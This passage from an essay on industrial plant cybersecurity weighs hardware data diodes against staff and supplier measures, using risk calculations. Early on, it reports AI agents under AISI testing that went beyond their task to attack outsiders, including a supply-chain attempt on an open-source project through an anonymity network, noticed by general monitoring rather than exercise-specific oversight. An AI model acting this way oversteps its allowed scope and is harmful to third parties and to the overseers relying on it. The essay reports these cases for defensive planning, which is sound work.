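AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the models' usual safety filters and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The expectation that the models would keep to their task failed, as did monitoring that was not designed to watch the exercise as it ran. General security monitoring detected the traffic, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*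 adds that a private testing company reported a similar case, following reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

In all of these cases the agents exchanged data with the internet in both directions, so their connections cannot have passed through a hardware one-way link. There seems to be no published case of an AI system sending a message backwards through such a link. This is weak evidence for the diode, because nobody seems to have set an AI agent that task, and the physics of the link is much better evidence.

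A diode would be hard to use in such tests because a model that runs on its maker's servers needs a two-way connection to the test network. A diode that pointed inward could let tools in and keep an agent's actions from getting out, but it would also stop the model from receiving data from the network. AISI has instead chosen two software measures, finer network controls and live monitoring.

The AISI incident matters to plants mainly because the agent attempted an attack through a supplier. Such attacks used to require patience and often someone close to the supplier. The agent worked remotely through an anonymity network and targeted a project that accepts contributions from strangers. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

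An agent that can repeat attacks with little effort could greatly raise the supplier's figure in the calculation. If each attempt on an open-source project had a 0.1% chance of success, an agent that tried 500 projects would have about a 39% chance of corrupting at least one. The corrupted code would still have to reach a plant's equipment and do something harmful there without further orders.

Even a diode's software can carry such code. The sending half of lidi, which uses large outside libraries, runs on a computer inside the control network. The maintainer's refusal stopped the attack in AISI's case, but the institute says the margin was narrow in several other cases and depended on human vigilance.

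### Hardware, staff and suppliers

People who recommend hardware isolation because of AI argue from economics as much as from physics. Story and den Besten warn that AI could expose more organisations to attacks through zero-days, which attackers have so far saved for valuable targets. A waterworks or a small refinery might then become worth attacking, and diodes would make sense for many more plants. Story and den Besten also cite an industry report that found diodes were less widely adopted than other security technologies and attributed this to their reputation for being complex and expensive.

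The opposing view is that such hardware draws money and attention away from people and suppliers. Few writers seem to say this outright, but it follows fairly naturally from the advice some of them give. After its incident, AISI recommended standard security measures, care in checking outside code, and basic security certification throughout an organisation's supply chain, but did not mention one-way hardware. Its advice is for organisations of every kind, most of which need inbound traffic, so it is not a judgement on what a reactor or refinery should do. The NRC asks for measures on both suppliers and defensive architecture, and its draft guide DG-5103 gives separate guidance on each.

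The worry about distraction is reasonable, because a manager who has paid $100,000 for a gateway may tell the board that the plant is isolated and cut the training budget. But the calculation gives a reason to think diodes and staff measures support each other. Suppose better handling of USB drives halves the chance of an attack by removable media.

| | Total chance before | After halving the media risk |
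|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no diode | 57% | 55% |
| Ordinary attacker, with a diode | 14.5% | 10% |
| Abler attacker, no diode | 93% | 92% |
| Abler attacker, with a diode | 28% | 19% |

The effort removes about a third of the remaining risk when the diode is in place. Without the diode, it achieves almost nothing, because an attacker who fails with a drive probably gets in over the network. The training that critics want to protect is therefore more useful once the network path is closed.

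The critics have a better case at a plant whose network defences are already very good. If an ordinary attacker's chance of success over the network is only 5%, a diode lowers the attacker's total chance of success from 19% to 14.5%, and the same money might do more if spent on checking suppliers. That assumes the 5% doesn't change. If new AI tools raised it to 30% and changed nothing else, the total would be 40% without a diode and still 14.5% with one.
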